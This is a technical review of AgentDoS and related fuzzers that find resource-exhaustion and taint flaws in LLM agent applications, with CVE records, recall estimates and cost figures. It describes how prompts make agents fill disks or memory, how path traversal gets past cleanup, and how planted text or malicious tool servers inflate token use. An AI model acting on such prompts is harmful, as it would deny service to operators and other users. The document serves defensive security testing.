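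The paper gives AutoGPT as its example of a fix. Users could download arbitrary files until the disk was full. AutoGPT now limits each download to 100 MB and each run's directory to 1 GB, and it deletes the directory when the task ends.

The limit on each download would not have been enough by itself. *CVE-2025-32422 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in which a user has AutoGPT download a list of files one by one. Its example of a "relatively small" file is 100 MB, exactly the size that the new limit allows. The directory limit stops such a run after ten files, and the deletion prevents leftovers from building up over many runs. Ten runs at once could still fill a 10 GB disk, unless AutoGPT also restricts the number of simultaneous runs.

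Rerunning AgentDoS on the patched version would be a poor way to check this, because the fuzzer's size filter could now drop the download tool before fuzzing starts. A tester would have to switch off that filter to check the directory limit and the deletion.

Developers of the other agents typically responded with stricter input validation, size limits, timeouts and quotas. Luo and colleagues also suggest monitoring resource use and suspending storage when usage looks abnormal. Suspending storage for everyone would keep the server running, but one user could still stop all the others from saving files. It would work better to track each user's consumption and suspend only the account responsible.

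### Severity ratings and patched versions

Since the paper, several AutoGPT flaws of this kind have become public with severity ratings. The ratings use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Besides the entry on repeated downloads, they include:

- MITRE's *AutoGPT has a DoS vulnerability in ReadRSSFeedBlock* (2026), on a news-feed reader that runs out of memory when it parses a deeply nested file.
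- NVD's *CVE-2025-32436 Detail* (2026), on a video tool that keeps its temporary files until the whole workflow has finished.
- OSV's *CVE-2025-32423* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, on a text-extraction tool that can use 50 GB of memory to process an input of about 10 KB.

| Flaw | Does the attacker need an account? | Rated effect on availability | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
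| Repeated downloads | No | High | 8.7 |
| Nested news feed | No | High | 8.7 |
| Undeleted video files | Yes | High | 7.1 |
| Text extraction | Yes | Low | 5.3 |

The "low" effect on availability in the bottom row seems too mild, because fifty gigabytes is more than most small servers have and the description itself ends in denial of service. Anyone who patches only flaws rated "high" would skip this one. The ratings also depend on how people deploy the software, because requiring an account offers little protection if anyone can sign up.

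GitHub assigned identifiers to these four flaws. It classified two of them, the downloads and the video files, under CWE-400, the broad category that MITRE discourages using for real vulnerabilities. It classified the other two under CWE-770, which at least identifies the missing limit.

GitHub reserved the identifier for the news-feed flaw in April 2025, and the public record followed ten months later, in February 2026. The October release notes from AutoGPT (2025), for version 0.6.32, include the line "Fixed various DoS vulnerabilities", and MITRE lists that version as the first without the flaw. Operators therefore had about four months to update before the details came out, but only if they noticed one line in a long list of changes.

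It is less clear when the disk flaws were fixed. Luo and colleagues cite the same code change for AutoGPT's new limits as MITRE's record does, which suggests that the limits arrived with version 0.6.32. But the NVD entry on downloads, published in June 2026, gives 0.6.63 as the fixed version, as do the entries on video files and on stored screenshots that fill the disk. The release notes from AutoGPT (2026) for 0.6.63 mention no fix for denial of service. The earlier change may have been incomplete, or whoever wrote the entries may have named the newest release at the time. Operators should use 0.6.63 or later, which is patched in either case.

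AutoGPT's developers have since also added workspace storage limits that depend on the user's tier, according to the May release notes (AutoGPT, 2026). A cap on each run doesn't limit total storage, because a user can start many runs.

The public records also suggest that the paper's totals of 20 disk and 16 memory flaws could be off by one or two. Luo and colleagues list one memory flaw in AutoGPT, but the records for version 0.6.32 describe at least three, in the news-feed reader, the text extractor, and a text summariser with the same 50 GB problem, which appears in OSV's *CVE-2025-32394* (2026). Somebody else may have reported the extra ones, or they may have labelled a memory flaw as a disk flaw.

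### About $25 per flaw

The fuzzing took 119 CPU hours in total and used an average of 9.32 million tokens per agent. Tokens are small pieces of text, and model providers charge by the number used. Luo and colleagues estimate the cost at $44.30 per agent, or $886 in total, at OpenAI's August 2025 prices. That is about $25 and 3.3 CPU hours for each flaw found.

AgentDoS spent 68.6% of its time rewriting prompts, 17.1% writing the first prompts, and 14.2% scoring and selecting them. Rewriting involves a lot of waiting for both the tested agent and the fuzzer's own model, so a faster model would help more than a faster processor.

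Someone planning a test should budget by the number of candidate sites, since agents differ so much in size. AgentDoS averages 3.5 minutes and 44 cents per site. At that rate, DeerFlow's six sites would take about 21 minutes and cost $2.60, while DB-GPT's 288 would take 17 hours and cost $126. These are rough figures, because a site that AgentDoS abandons after three minutes costs much less than one it tests for the full twenty.

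The estimate leaves out the human work of setting up each agent, settling doubtful lifetimes and reviewing the reports. It is also unclear whether the 9.32 million tokens include those that the tested agents used for their own model calls. If they don't, the full cost could be considerably higher, because an agent sends its system prompt, and often the conversation history, with every request. A developer could still afford to repeat the test before each major release, even at several times the price.

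### Why recall is probably nearer half than 95%

The published recall of 94.7% means that AgentDoS found 36 of 38 known flaws, which it did by testing all 2,025 candidate sites. The researchers found the other two by reading the code around 103 randomly chosen unflagged sites. AgentFuzz, the rival tool in the evaluation, found only flaws that AgentDoS also found.

| Verdict on the unflagged site | Sites |
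| --- | --- |
| A user cannot control the operation | 98 |
| The model's context window ends the session first | 1 |
| Exhausting the server would take impractically long | 2 |
| Real flaw that AgentDoS missed | 2 |

If 103 sites contain two missed flaws, the sites that nobody read probably contain more. Luo and colleagues do not make this extrapolation, but their figures are enough to do it:

- Unflagged sites: 2,025 − 36 = 1,989
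- Expected missed flaws: 1,989 × 2/103 ≈ 39
- Estimated recall: 36 / (36 + 39) = 48%

Two flaws are very little to extrapolate from. The 95% confidence interval for the share of unflagged sites with a flaw runs from about 0.24% to 6.8%, which corresponds to between 5 and 136 missed flaws and a recall between 88% and 21%. Even the highest recall in this range is below the published 94.7%, because the published figure in effect assumes that the other 1,886 unflagged sites contain no flaws.

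The estimated recall also depends on what counts as a flaw. One of the two impractical sites is in RAGFlow, where the application stores the model's answers. A typical answer is about 2 KB, and Luo and colleagues calculate that exhausting the server would take more than 24 hours. But filling 4 GB would take two million such answers, or about 230 days for a user who receives one every ten seconds. Leaving this site out seems right, at least for answers of ordinary length. Counting both impractical sites as flaws would lower the recall to 32%.

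An attacker could, however, exploit the missed flaws in a reasonable time by getting around an existing safeguard. SuperAGI, for example, saves downloads in a working directory and deletes everything in it after each chat. A specially formed file name can make the program save the file elsewhere, a weakness called path traversal. The cleanup then misses the file, and repeated downloads fill the disk.

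AgentDoS isn't designed to look for the SuperAGI flaw, because its exploiter tries to make a task larger, while the flaw depends on the file's name. The flaw combines a taint-style vulnerability with resource exhaustion, so a fuzzer would have to vary both the content of the request and the amount of data. The simple fix is for the program to work out the file's full path before writing and refuse if it lies outside the working directory.

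The count of 39 misses could be wrong even if the rate of two in 103 is right. Some missed sites may share a cause. For instance, if several of SuperAGI's tools save files through the same faulty code, one repair would fix them all, and a developer would count them as one flaw. The verdicts also come from reading code, without trying to exhaust the server from each site. A reader can overlook a way for a user to control an operation, especially when the data passes through a model first.

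A better design would sample each of the three lifetimes separately. A random sample of 103 unflagged sites would include about 80 short-lived ones and only eight full-lifecycle ones, although the full-lifecycle sites are the most likely to have flaws. The 20 agents have only 159 unflagged full-lifecycle sites in total, so one person could read them all in about 40 hours, at 15 minutes each. The recall for that group would then no longer depend on extrapolation.

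### Flaws outside the candidate list

The 48% estimate covers only the 2,025 candidate sites. It leaves out flaws at sites that the static analysis never listed or that its filters removed. AutoGPT has at least three such flaws, so the share of all resource-exhaustion flaws that AgentDoS found must be lower.

One concerns AutoGPT's logs. According to *CVE-2025-32425* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, AutoGPT printed a record of each run to the console, and Docker saved that output to disk without a size limit, so heavy use could eventually fill the disk. The logs are full-lifecycle data, and all the AutoGPT flaws in the paper are short-lived, so this flaw cannot be one of the 36. AgentDoS would have had trouble finding it because Docker writes the logs to disk, and AutoGPT's own code contains no file operation to target. Version 0.6.32 fixed the flaw, which has a severity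 score of 5.1.

Another lets users enter expensive expressions in text templates, which can use up the server's processor time as well as its memory. OSV's *CVE-2026-33235* describes complete outages that last until an administrator steps in. AgentDoS measures only memory and disk space, so it would have detected at most the memory use.

The third doesn't involve the model. AutoGPT has a web address for downloading an agent's definition as a file. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-33232* explains that the server created a temporary file for each request and failed to delete it. Anyone could send these requests without logging in. The flaw affected versions 0.4.2 to 0.6.51. It is a clear example of full-lifecycle storage, in the agent where AgentDoS found the most flaws. But no prompt triggers it, so ordinary web-application testing would be more likely than AgentDoS to find it.

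## Comparison with conventional fuzzers and other agent fuzzers

Luo and colleagues compared AgentDoS only with AgentFuzz. They argue that a conventional byte-level fuzzer would fail, but they did not test this by running one on any of the 20 agents.

### A fair test of a conventional fuzzer

The argument is convincing for a fuzzer that starts from an unrelated prompt, but weaker for one that starts from a good prompt. Suppose the first prompt tells the agent to download one of the 100 MB test files, and the agent never deletes its downloads. A fuzzer that changes a few letters mostly produces typos that don't change what the agent does, so nearly every prompt leaves another 100 MB on the disk. At ten seconds each, a hundred prompts fill 10 GB in 17 minutes, within AgentDoS's 20-minute limit. If half the edits damaged the web address, the fuzzer would need 33 minutes and would miss the flaw.

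A fair test would give every fuzzer the same agents, candidate sites, oracle, time limit, starting prompts and test files. It would then compare at least four ways of choosing the next prompt:

- Send the starting prompt again unchanged.
- Edit random characters.
- Fill in a template with a randomly chosen tool, file and number of repetitions.
- Let AgentDoS score and rewrite the prompts.

Resending the same prompt takes almost no effort to try. If it exposed most of the 14 full-lifecycle flaws, finding them would not require a fuzzer that understands language. The template would probably be the strongest alternative, since it never produces gibberish and its author needs only the list of tools to write it.

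A tester could also call the download function directly from a test harness. A fuzzer like MemLock could then vary the function's arguments without waiting for a model. This would show whether the function has a limit, but not whether a chat user can get the model to call it.

*PBFuzz* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares a fuzzer that relies on a language model with other fuzzers on ordinary programs. The tool had one 30-minute run on each target in Magma, a benchmark of known bugs. Most of the other fuzzers had ten 24-hour runs, and a bug counted if any of the ten runs triggered it. PBFuzz triggered 57 bugs (59 according to the paper's introduction), and the best rival, a version of AFL++, triggered 49. Six of the 57 came from entry points that the other fuzzers had not used, so the like-for-like result is 51 against 49. PBFuzz triggered 19 bugs that this version of AFL++ missed, and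 missed 11 that AFL++ triggered.

The AgentDoS benchmark favours AgentDoS more than Magma favours PBFuzz. Of the 38 flaws in the benchmark, 36 are included because AgentDoS found them. A new comparison should add flaws from other sources, such as the public AutoGPT records that AgentDoS's results do not cover.

### How AgentFuzz works

AgentFuzz is a directed grey-box fuzzer for taint-style vulnerabilities. Its sinks are operations that run code or commands, query a database, fill in a template or send a network request. Liu and colleagues found 828 sinks in their 20 agents. AgentFuzz traces the call chain to each sink, has a language model write a first prompt for each chain, then selects and rewrites prompts much as AgentDoS does.

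It ranks prompts by this score:

score = 0.5 × S + 0.5 × D − P

- S, the semantic score, is a language model's mark from 0 to 10. The model compares the names of the methods that ran with the names in the call chain.
- D, the distance score, is the same 1/x term that AgentDoS uses.
- P, the penalty, is 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has already selected the prompt, plus 0.1 for each time it has selected the call chain.

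AgentDoS kept this structure but replaced the single mark with three, added the resource score and raised the penalty to a full point per selection. As a result, a two-point lead between two prompts for the same call chain lasts two selections in AgentDoS, compared with ten in AgentFuzz.

AgentFuzz has two mutators, and a language model picks one of them each time. The functionality mutator rewrites the prompt so that the agent selects the right component, and AgentDoS's explorer is a close copy of it. The argument mutator deals with conditions in the code. Suppose a tool processes a file only if its name ends in ".csv", and the prompt asks for "sales.txt". The mutator works in four steps:

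1. It compares the run with the path to the sink and finds the first condition that failed, here the check on the file name.
2. It runs the component again with the arguments treated as unknowns and records what the condition requires of them.
3. It passes these requirements to a constraint solver, which returns a value that meets them, such as "a.csv".
4. It looks for the longest piece of text that the prompt and the old argument share, "sales.txt", and replaces it in the prompt.

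The last step works because models usually copy names and addresses from the prompt into the tool call unchanged. It would fail if the user wrote "last month's sales file" and the model worked out the file name. AgentDoS has no such mutator, so when a tool accepts only certain inputs, AgentDoS's language model has to infer which ones from the code or from failed attempts.

When a prompt reaches the sink (the dangerous operation), AgentFuzz stops rewriting it and inserts a harmless test value into the part that feeds the sink. Its oracle reports a flaw if that value reaches the sink.

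AgentFuzz reported 34 flaws in 14 of the 20 agents, and all the reports were correct. It spent up to five minutes on each site, and used 69 CPU hours in total and an average of 0.69 million tokens per agent.

AgentFuzz's published recall of 97.1% has the same weakness as AgentDoS's. Liu and colleagues read the code at 83 of the 794 sites that AgentFuzz had not flagged and found one real flaw. If the unread sites had flaws at the same rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten in total and its recall would be 78%, although a single miss is very weak evidence. In the missed flaw, the agent stores part of the prompt and uses it dangerously only in a later exchange of the same session. AgentFuzz looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, so it was not designed to find this one.

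### AgentFuzz as the baseline

Luo and colleagues gave AgentFuzz the candidate sites from AgentDoS and the same oracle, and left everything else unchanged. AgentFuzz found three of the 38 flaws. The paper attributes five of the 35 misses to lifetimes and the other 30 to AgentFuzz having no way to measure or increase resource use.

The explanation for the five is sound because AgentFuzz opens a new session for every prompt, which clears long-lived data before it can build up, and AgentDoS found exactly five flaws that depend on this buildup.

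The explanation for the other 30 misses is too simple, partly because AgentFuzz's misses include the two flaws that AgentDoS also missed. One of these, the SuperAGI flaw that depends on an unusual file name, cannot be among the five because its data persists after the session ends. AgentDoS missed this flaw even with full resource guidance, so a lack of guidance does not explain why AgentFuzz missed it.

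For the rest, several things differed at once:

- AgentFuzz had no resource score.
- It had no exploiter. It is built to stop rewriting as soon as a prompt reaches the sink, which is where AgentDoS starts making the task more demanding.
- It apparently had no test files. The paper describes giving the addresses of the prepared files only to the exploiter, so AgentFuzz would have had to come up with something large to download by itself.
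- It may have had less time. Its normal limit is five minutes per site, and the paper does not state whether the researchers raised it to 20. At ten seconds per prompt, five minutes is enough for 30 downloads of 100 MB, which fill less than a third of a 10 GB disk.

The missing files alone could account for many of the misses. A simple check would be to run AgentFuzz with the file addresses, then also let it continue after it reaches the sink, and finally add the resource score. The result of 36 against 3 shows that a fuzzer for taint-style flaws does not find resource exhaustion without changes, but it is much weaker evidence that resource feedback caused the gap.

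### The missing ablation

An ablation removes one part of a system to measure how much that part contributes. Luo and colleagues tested three reduced versions of AgentDoS on the same agents:

| Version | Flaws found | Flaws missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete AgentDoS | 36 | 2 |
| Fixed starting prompts instead of generated ones | 31 | 7 |
| Random choice of seed | 25 | 13 |
| No rewriting | 16 | 22 |

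The paper's text gives nine misses for random choice, but its table gives 13. The table is probably right, because 25 detections and 13 misses total 38, and 25 out of 38 matches the stated recall of 65.7%. The AgentFuzz paper reports nine misses for its own random-choice version, so the sentence may be a leftover.

The last row weakens the explanation for AgentFuzz's misses. The version without rewriting has no exploiter, and so presumably no test files, yet it found 16 flaws to AgentFuzz's three. At most five of the 13 extra flaws can be long-lived ones, so AgentDoS found at least eight others that AgentFuzz missed, using only its starting prompts. A lack of mutations that increase resource use cannot explain those eight, and the resource score could have helped only by determining which starting prompt to send again. A longer time limit may be part of the explanation, and so may better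 starting prompts, since AgentDoS also shows the model the system prompt.

None of the versions removes the resource score alone. The version that chooses seeds at random drops the functionality score, the resource score and the repetition penalty together, and it finds 11 fewer flaws. Ranking prompts by resource score might account for all 11, or for only one or two if most of the loss comes from dropping the language model's marks. The resource score could also help the exploiter, which receives the scores of earlier prompts when it writes a new one, but the paper does not state whether it still received them in the random version.

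Setting the weight β to zero would measure the effect on ranking, and hiding the scores from the exploiter would measure the effect on rewriting. A full campaign costs about $886, so three runs each of the complete system and the two modified versions would cost about $8,000. The repeats matter because a difference of two or three flaws between single runs could easily be due to chance.

The developers of AgentFuzz and VeriGrey did test versions without their main signal, but the contribution of AgentDoS's resource score remains unmeasured.

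### ChainFuzzer and chains of tools

A tool that is safe by itself can be dangerous when it runs after another tool. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks for a patch to fix a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step makes sense, but together they let a stranger who publishes a web page choose what code the agent executes.

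ChainFuzzer starts from tools that contain a dangerous operation and works backwards. It connects two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or saves data that the other can later read. A language model then discards the many chains that no realistic task would need. A manual check of 200 of the remaining chains found 183 entirely correct.

To get the agent to follow a chain of tool calls, ChainFuzzer then writes a prompt, runs it and compares the tools the agent called with the intended sequence. If they don't match, a language model identifies the cause, such as a missing file that a later step needed, and changes only the part of the prompt responsible. ChainFuzzer accepts a prompt after five successful runs in a row. It then tests whether outside data can reach the dangerous operation, using a separate oracle for each type of flaw.

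In 20 agents with 998 tools, ChainFuzzer confirmed 365 flaws, 302 of which need more than one tool. The dangerous operations are in only 199 of the tools, which average nearly two flaws each. Chains that end in the same tool may be counted separately even if one repair would fix them all, so developers might need to make far fewer than 365 repairs. Wu and colleagues report no CVE identifiers, which would have roughly indicated how many flaws outsiders consider distinct.

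ChainFuzzer does not look for resource exhaustion, but a chain of tools could cause that too. Suppose one tool downloads papers, with a sensible size limit on each, and another loads every file in the folder to write a summary. Fifty 80 MB papers take up 4 GB, which fits on a 10 GB disk but cannot be loaded by a server with 4 GB of memory. AgentDoS might find this by chance, but it rewrites prompts for one sink at a time and has no step that looks for another tool whose output could overload that sink.

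#### How often the same prompt works twice

Wu and colleagues also measured how reliably a prompt produces its intended behaviour. They took 200 chains and ran each prompt ten times. The first version of a prompt completed the intended chain in 27% of runs, and the repaired version in 95%. Only 9.5% of the first versions succeeded five times out of five, compared with 92.5% of the repaired versions.

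These chains are long, averaging 3.7 links and so nearly five tools. If every step were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, a 27% success rate for the whole chain would mean about 76% for each step, and 95% would mean about 99%. Most of AgentDoS's prompts need only one tool, so they should succeed more often than 27% of the time. But AgentDoS scores each prompt on a single run, so at 76% a good prompt would still get a misleadingly low score about one time in four.

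Five successes in a row suggest that a prompt works reliably, but do not prove it. A prompt that works 80% of the time passes this test about once in three attempts, and five out of five is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. A failed first replay is therefore not enough reason for a developer to dismiss a report.

Flaws that build up over time are easier to reproduce than flaws triggered by a single prompt. If 100 downloads would fill the disk and each has a 95% chance of happening, the disk will be about 95% full after the sequence, and a few more prompts will fill it. When a single prompt has to exhaust the memory, one wrong tool choice makes the replay fail. A report on a short-lived flaw should therefore include how often the prompt triggered it, for example "nine times out of ten".

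### The three agent fuzzers side by side

| | AgentFuzz | ChainFuzzer | AgentDoS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Unchecked input reaching a dangerous operation | The same, mostly through several tools | Exhaustion of memory or disk |
| Signal | Semantic score and distance | Difference between actual and intended tool sequence | Functionality score and resource use |
| Oracle | Test value reaches the operation | Separate check for each type of operation | Agent stops responding while the sink runs |
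| Candidates | 828 sites | 2,388 chains | 2,025 sites |
| Model in the tested agents | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4.1 |
| Tokens per agent | 0.69 million | 6.04 million | 9.32 million |
| Flaws found | 34 in 14 of 20 agents | 365 in 19 of 20 agents | 36 in 16 of 20 agents |

The flaw counts can't be used to rank the tools, because the tools look for different things and count them differently, and the tested agents ran on different models. Each study tested 20 agents, but only ten agents appear in all three sets, in versions from different dates. A high count from one tool also does not imply a high count from another. AgentFuzz found seven flaws in Bisheng, more than in any other agent, while AgentDoS found none there.

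The number of tokens used per flaw is also a poor basis for comparison. AgentDoS used about 5.2 million, AgentFuzz 0.4 million and ChainFuzzer 0.3 million. AgentDoS had more than twice as many sites to test as AgentFuzz and up to four times as long to test each one. It also has to keep testing after it reaches the sink, whereas AgentFuzz usually needs to reach it only once. A team needs to run both kinds of test if it wants to cover both kinds of flaw.

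### Language models in the fuzzing of ordinary programs

AgentDoS has a language model write every test. Fuzzers for ordinary programs increasingly have the model write code once and then run that code thousands of times, because model calls are far slower than the programs being tested.

*Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (Xu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) describes HGFuzzer, which has the model write code that leads directly to the target. In one example, a flaw in an image library appears only if the file starts with "P6", its maximum colour value is below 255 and the program uses a particular colour format. Random edits rarely satisfy all three conditions. HGFuzzer's model reads the functions in the call chain, lists the conditions, and writes a harness, some starting files that meet them and a mutator suited to the target. HGFuzzer triggered 17 of 20 known flaws, 11 of them within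 a minute, while three earlier directed fuzzers triggered five or six each. It also found nine new flaws, all with CVE identifiers.

*Locus* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) adds milestones to the program instead. One flaw in the image library libpng requires a file with a colour palette, but the code that handles palettes is as many steps from the flaw as the code for other parts of the file, so a fuzzer guided by distance does not favour files with palettes. Locus inserts a check that ends the run early if the file has no palette. With this three-line change, AFLGo triggered the flaw eight times faster. Locus uses symbolic execution to verify that a check never rejects an input that would have triggered the target flaw. The average speed-up across eight fuzzers was 41.6-fold, but results varied widely, and the speed-up for AFL++ was 15-fold.

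PBFuzz gives the model more independence. An agent reads the code, hypothesizes what triggers the bug and writes an input generator with adjustable parameters. Triggering one overflow in the XML library libxml2 requires elements nested about ten deep with names of about 70 characters. An off-the-shelf coding agent understood this bug but wrote its test files one by one, kept making them flat, and stopped after 15. PBFuzz varied depth and name length automatically and triggered the bug on its 156th input. AFL++ needed about 20 hours and succeeded in six of ten runs.

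These results come mostly from known bugs in public libraries, and the models may have seen descriptions of those bugs in training. The tools also start with a specific target, while AgentDoS has to try 2,025 candidates, most of them harmless. Their speed-ups would not fully carry over to agent testing, because each test still has to wait for the agent's own model.

Two of the ideas would still suit resource testing. A model could write a generator once for each tool, with file size, number of files and number of sessions as parameters, and the fuzzer could increase these values without asking the model for each new prompt. Milestones like those in Locus could also save time by letting the fuzzer stop a run early, for example when the agent's model has chosen the calculator but the target is the downloader. The fuzzer must stop only if no later step could call the downloader, which is harder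 to establish for an agent than for an image library.

### AI agents that read the code

An AI agent can also look for flaws by reading the source code and then testing for the flaws it suspects. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the agent maps the software's components and entry points, proposes possible flaws, tries to confirm them by running inputs or asking another agent, and reports the confirmed ones. The proposals can come from the agent alone or from existing tools such as fuzzers.

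Combining language models with fuzzing works well on ordinary software. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) has language models mark suspicious points in the code and uses coverage-guided fuzzing to test them. It detected 36 of the 40 flaws in a benchmark and found 41 new ones in 19 projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. Maintainers have confirmed 26 of the new flaws and fixed 23. Conventional fuzzers had already been run on these projects, so the new flaws are good evidence that code reading helps find flaws that conventional fuzzing misses.

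*Argus* (2026), which centres its static analysis on a language model, reports new flaws with CVE identifiers in popular repositories and notes that models can help find sinks nobody has listed. AgentDoS could benefit from such a step because its fixed list of sinks omits database writes.

Published results on agent software mostly concern flaws other than resource exhaustion. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, lists AgentFuzz as one of its few examples of zero-day discovery. *Agent Audit* (2026) presents a scanner for agents' Python code and configuration files, along with a benchmark of 42 flaws in 22 samples. The benchmark covers code execution, leaked credentials and unsafe configuration of tool connections, but not memory or disk exhaustion. *AgentLens* (2026) proposes a graph-guided security audit for agents.

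A code-reading agent seems well suited to finding resource exhaustion flaws. The main questions are whether anything limits the size of the data and whether anything deletes it, and reading a few functions is often enough to answer both. Luo and colleagues read the code to find the two known flaws that AgentDoS missed. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, reading all 2,025 candidate sites would take about 10 million tokens, compared with the 186 million that AgentDoS used.

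An agent that reads code would probably raise false alarms, as LLMSmith does. A language model should do better than LLMSmith's fixed rules, but it could still miss a limit set in another module or in the server's configuration. It makes sense to have the agent read every candidate first, then run the fuzzer on those that seem to have no limit. A useful trial would run the agent on the same versions of the 20 applications, without access to the 38 published flaws, and count how many of those flaws it finds and how many of its other reports can be reproduced in a running copy.

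## Testing without the source code

AgentDoS needs the application's source code, which vendors of commercial agents rarely publish. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot apply it directly to OpenAI's GPTs or to agents on the Coze platform. The source code requirement covers two kinds of access. AgentDoS reads the code to find sinks, lifetimes, call chains and size checks. It also controls the machine that runs the agent, so it can measure memory and disk space, record which functions ran and capture the system prompt.

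A company that installs a closed program on its own server can control the machine but cannot read the code, while a customer of a hosted service can do neither.

| Step in AgentDoS | Open-source agent | Closed program on the tester's server | Vendor's hosted service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List sinks and size checks | Yes | No, the tester aims at tools instead | No, the tester aims at advertised features |
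| Determine how long data lasts | From the code | By experiment | Rarely possible |
| Capture the system prompt | Yes | Usually, by recording calls to the model | No |
| Record what the agent did | Functions and tool calls | Tool calls, files and network connections | Only what the interface shows |
| Measure memory and disk space | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rewrite prompts using feedback | Yes | Yes | Yes, with much weaker feedback |
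| Confirm that the server runs out | Yes | Yes, without identifying the line of code | Not acceptable on a shared service |

A tester can record calls to the model if the operator can route them through a proxy, a server that forwards messages and keeps a copy. The copy contains the system prompt and every tool call, so the tester could also guide the fuzzing with tool sequences, as VeriGrey does.

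### A closed program on the tester's own server

Most of the method survives here, because a tester can discover by experiment much of what AgentDoS reads in the code. Suppose three agents each download a 300 MB file, and the tester reads the disk space in use at four moments:

| Moment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the prompt | 2.0 GB | 2.0 GB | 2.0 GB |
| During the exchange | 2.3 GB | 2.3 GB | 2.3 GB |
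| After the exchange | 2.0 GB | 2.3 GB | 2.3 GB |
| After the session ends | 2.0 GB | 2.0 GB | 2.3 GB |
| Lifetime | Short-lived | Long-lived | Full-lifecycle |

The experiment takes a few minutes per tool. Its results can be misleading if the agent cleans up on a schedule, so the tester should measure agent C's disk use again the next day. The tester should also repeat memory readings, because Python may not return freed memory to the operating system. To look for a size limit, the tester can request files of 10, 100 and 1,000 MB and see whether disk use stops growing.

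Choosing targets is harder without the source code. AgentDoS had about 100 candidate sites per agent, while a system prompt may list only ten tools. Ten targets are quicker to test, but one tool can contain several sinks, some of which run only with an option that the description doesn't mention. The tool list also omits logs and conversation history. Every prompt adds to both, so a long series of ordinary prompts would test them.

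The tester also loses the distance to the sink. This probably matters little, since distance adds at most half a point to a prompt's selection score. The tester could still report the prompts and the folder that filled up, but the vendor would have to find the faulty code.

### Response time as a signal

For services that nobody outside the vendor can measure directly, Luo and colleagues suggest using response latency or other side channels, meaning information that a system unintentionally reveals through its behaviour. They did not test this idea.

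Response time is a poor substitute for a memory reading because the model usually accounts for most of it. Suppose an agent takes 20 seconds to reply on average, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, nearly all of it due to the model. A demanding prompt makes the application load a large page, which adds 2 seconds. If the tester times an ordinary prompt and the demanding one once each, the difference between the two times has a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 seconds, far more than the 2-second delay. If the times are normally distributed, the demanding prompt would appear faster in 39% of such comparisons.

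Averaging n runs of each prompt divides the standard deviation by √n:

| Runs of each prompt | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of ranking the two prompts correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.1 seconds | 61% |
| 10 | 2.2 seconds | 81% |
| 50 | 1.0 second | 98% |

The 100 runs in the last row take 35 minutes and compare only two prompts, while AgentDoS allows 20 minutes for an entire sink. Response time is more useful for large effects. If the application added 20 seconds instead of 2, one run of each prompt would rank them correctly 99.8% of the time.

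Timing only the tool would help more than repeating each prompt more times. Some agents display when a tool starts and finishes. If that interval has a standard deviation of only 1 second, two runs of each prompt are as good as 50 runs timed from start to finish.

Repeating the measurements removes random variation but not a consistent bias. The tester should alternate the two prompts so that a busy period at the model provider affects both equally. Even then, the demanding prompt may make the model write a longer answer. In *OTora*, a shopping agent's response time rose from 30 to 325 seconds because planted text made the model reason for longer. A fuzzer guided by response time would favour such a prompt even if the application stored almost nothing as a result.

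*OTora* also provides some evidence that repeated runs help. Its search runs each candidate text with three random seeds and penalises texts whose effect varies between runs. Adding this penalty raised the share of runs in which the planted text took effect from 74% to 92%. However, the search counted reasoning tokens, which are less noisy than response times.

### Disks that fill without slowing down

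Even perfect measurements of response time would be of little use for detecting a disk that fills slowly. At 10 MB per second, a 300 MB download takes 30 seconds whether the agent deletes the file afterwards or keeps it. If the agent keeps every file, the 33rd download takes as long as the first, and the 34th fills a 10 GB disk. Response time therefore cannot distinguish a safe downloader from a vulnerable one until the disk is almost full. This gap is serious because 14 of the 36 flaws that AgentDoS found involve files that the agent never deletes.

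Memory use is slightly easier to observe, because when memory runs short, the operating system may move data to disk, which slows the agent down. But that happens only near the limit, too late to guide most of the search.

A tester who hosts the test file can learn more from the web server's log. If the agent always stops fetching a 200 MB file at 100 MB, it evidently has a size limit. If it fetches the same file twice in one exchange, it does not remove duplicates. The tester cannot tell from the log whether the agent kept the file, but could ask for it again in a new session. If the agent opens the file without another download, it was still stored. If it does not, the file may still be stored, because the vulnerable downloader described earlier gives each session its own folder and leaves old files in folders that later sessions do not check.

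### Why a live service is the wrong place to test

AgentDoS confirms a flaw by making the agent stop responding. On a shared service, that would cut off real users and could destroy their unfinished work. The result would also be weak evidence, because a hosted service may spread requests over many servers and add more when demand rises. An outsider could not tell what caused a slowdown or restore a clean state to repeat the test.

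Researchers have found other ways to study the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, searched for short prompts that make a model produce extremely long answers. They ran their stress tests on university servers, with the administrators' permission. They sent commercial services only a limited number of queries, within the published usage rules, and notified the providers in October 2025. (The abstract could give the impression that commercial services slowed to 1% of their normal throughput, but that figure comes from the researchers' own servers.)

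The vendor of a hosted agent could give the tester access to resource readings from a separate copy with a fixed memory and disk quota. The tester would then have nearly everything in the middle column of the access table without the vendor having to reveal any code.

### Tokens, delays and bills

Several studies have measured resource exhaustion by the number of tokens a model processes, the delay or the cost. These studies cover the model's work but not the files or chat history on the application's server.

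Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, studied agents that use a tool server controlled by an attacker. The server prolongs the exchange over several calls, each with a lot of text from the model, before it returns the correct result. In the case with the largest relative increase, average output per request rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, a factor of 658. Much of that factor is due to the unusually short output without the attack. Across six models and two benchmarks, the factors ranged from 66 to 658, but average outputs under attack ranged only from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens, so the absolute number of tokens is a better guide to the cost.

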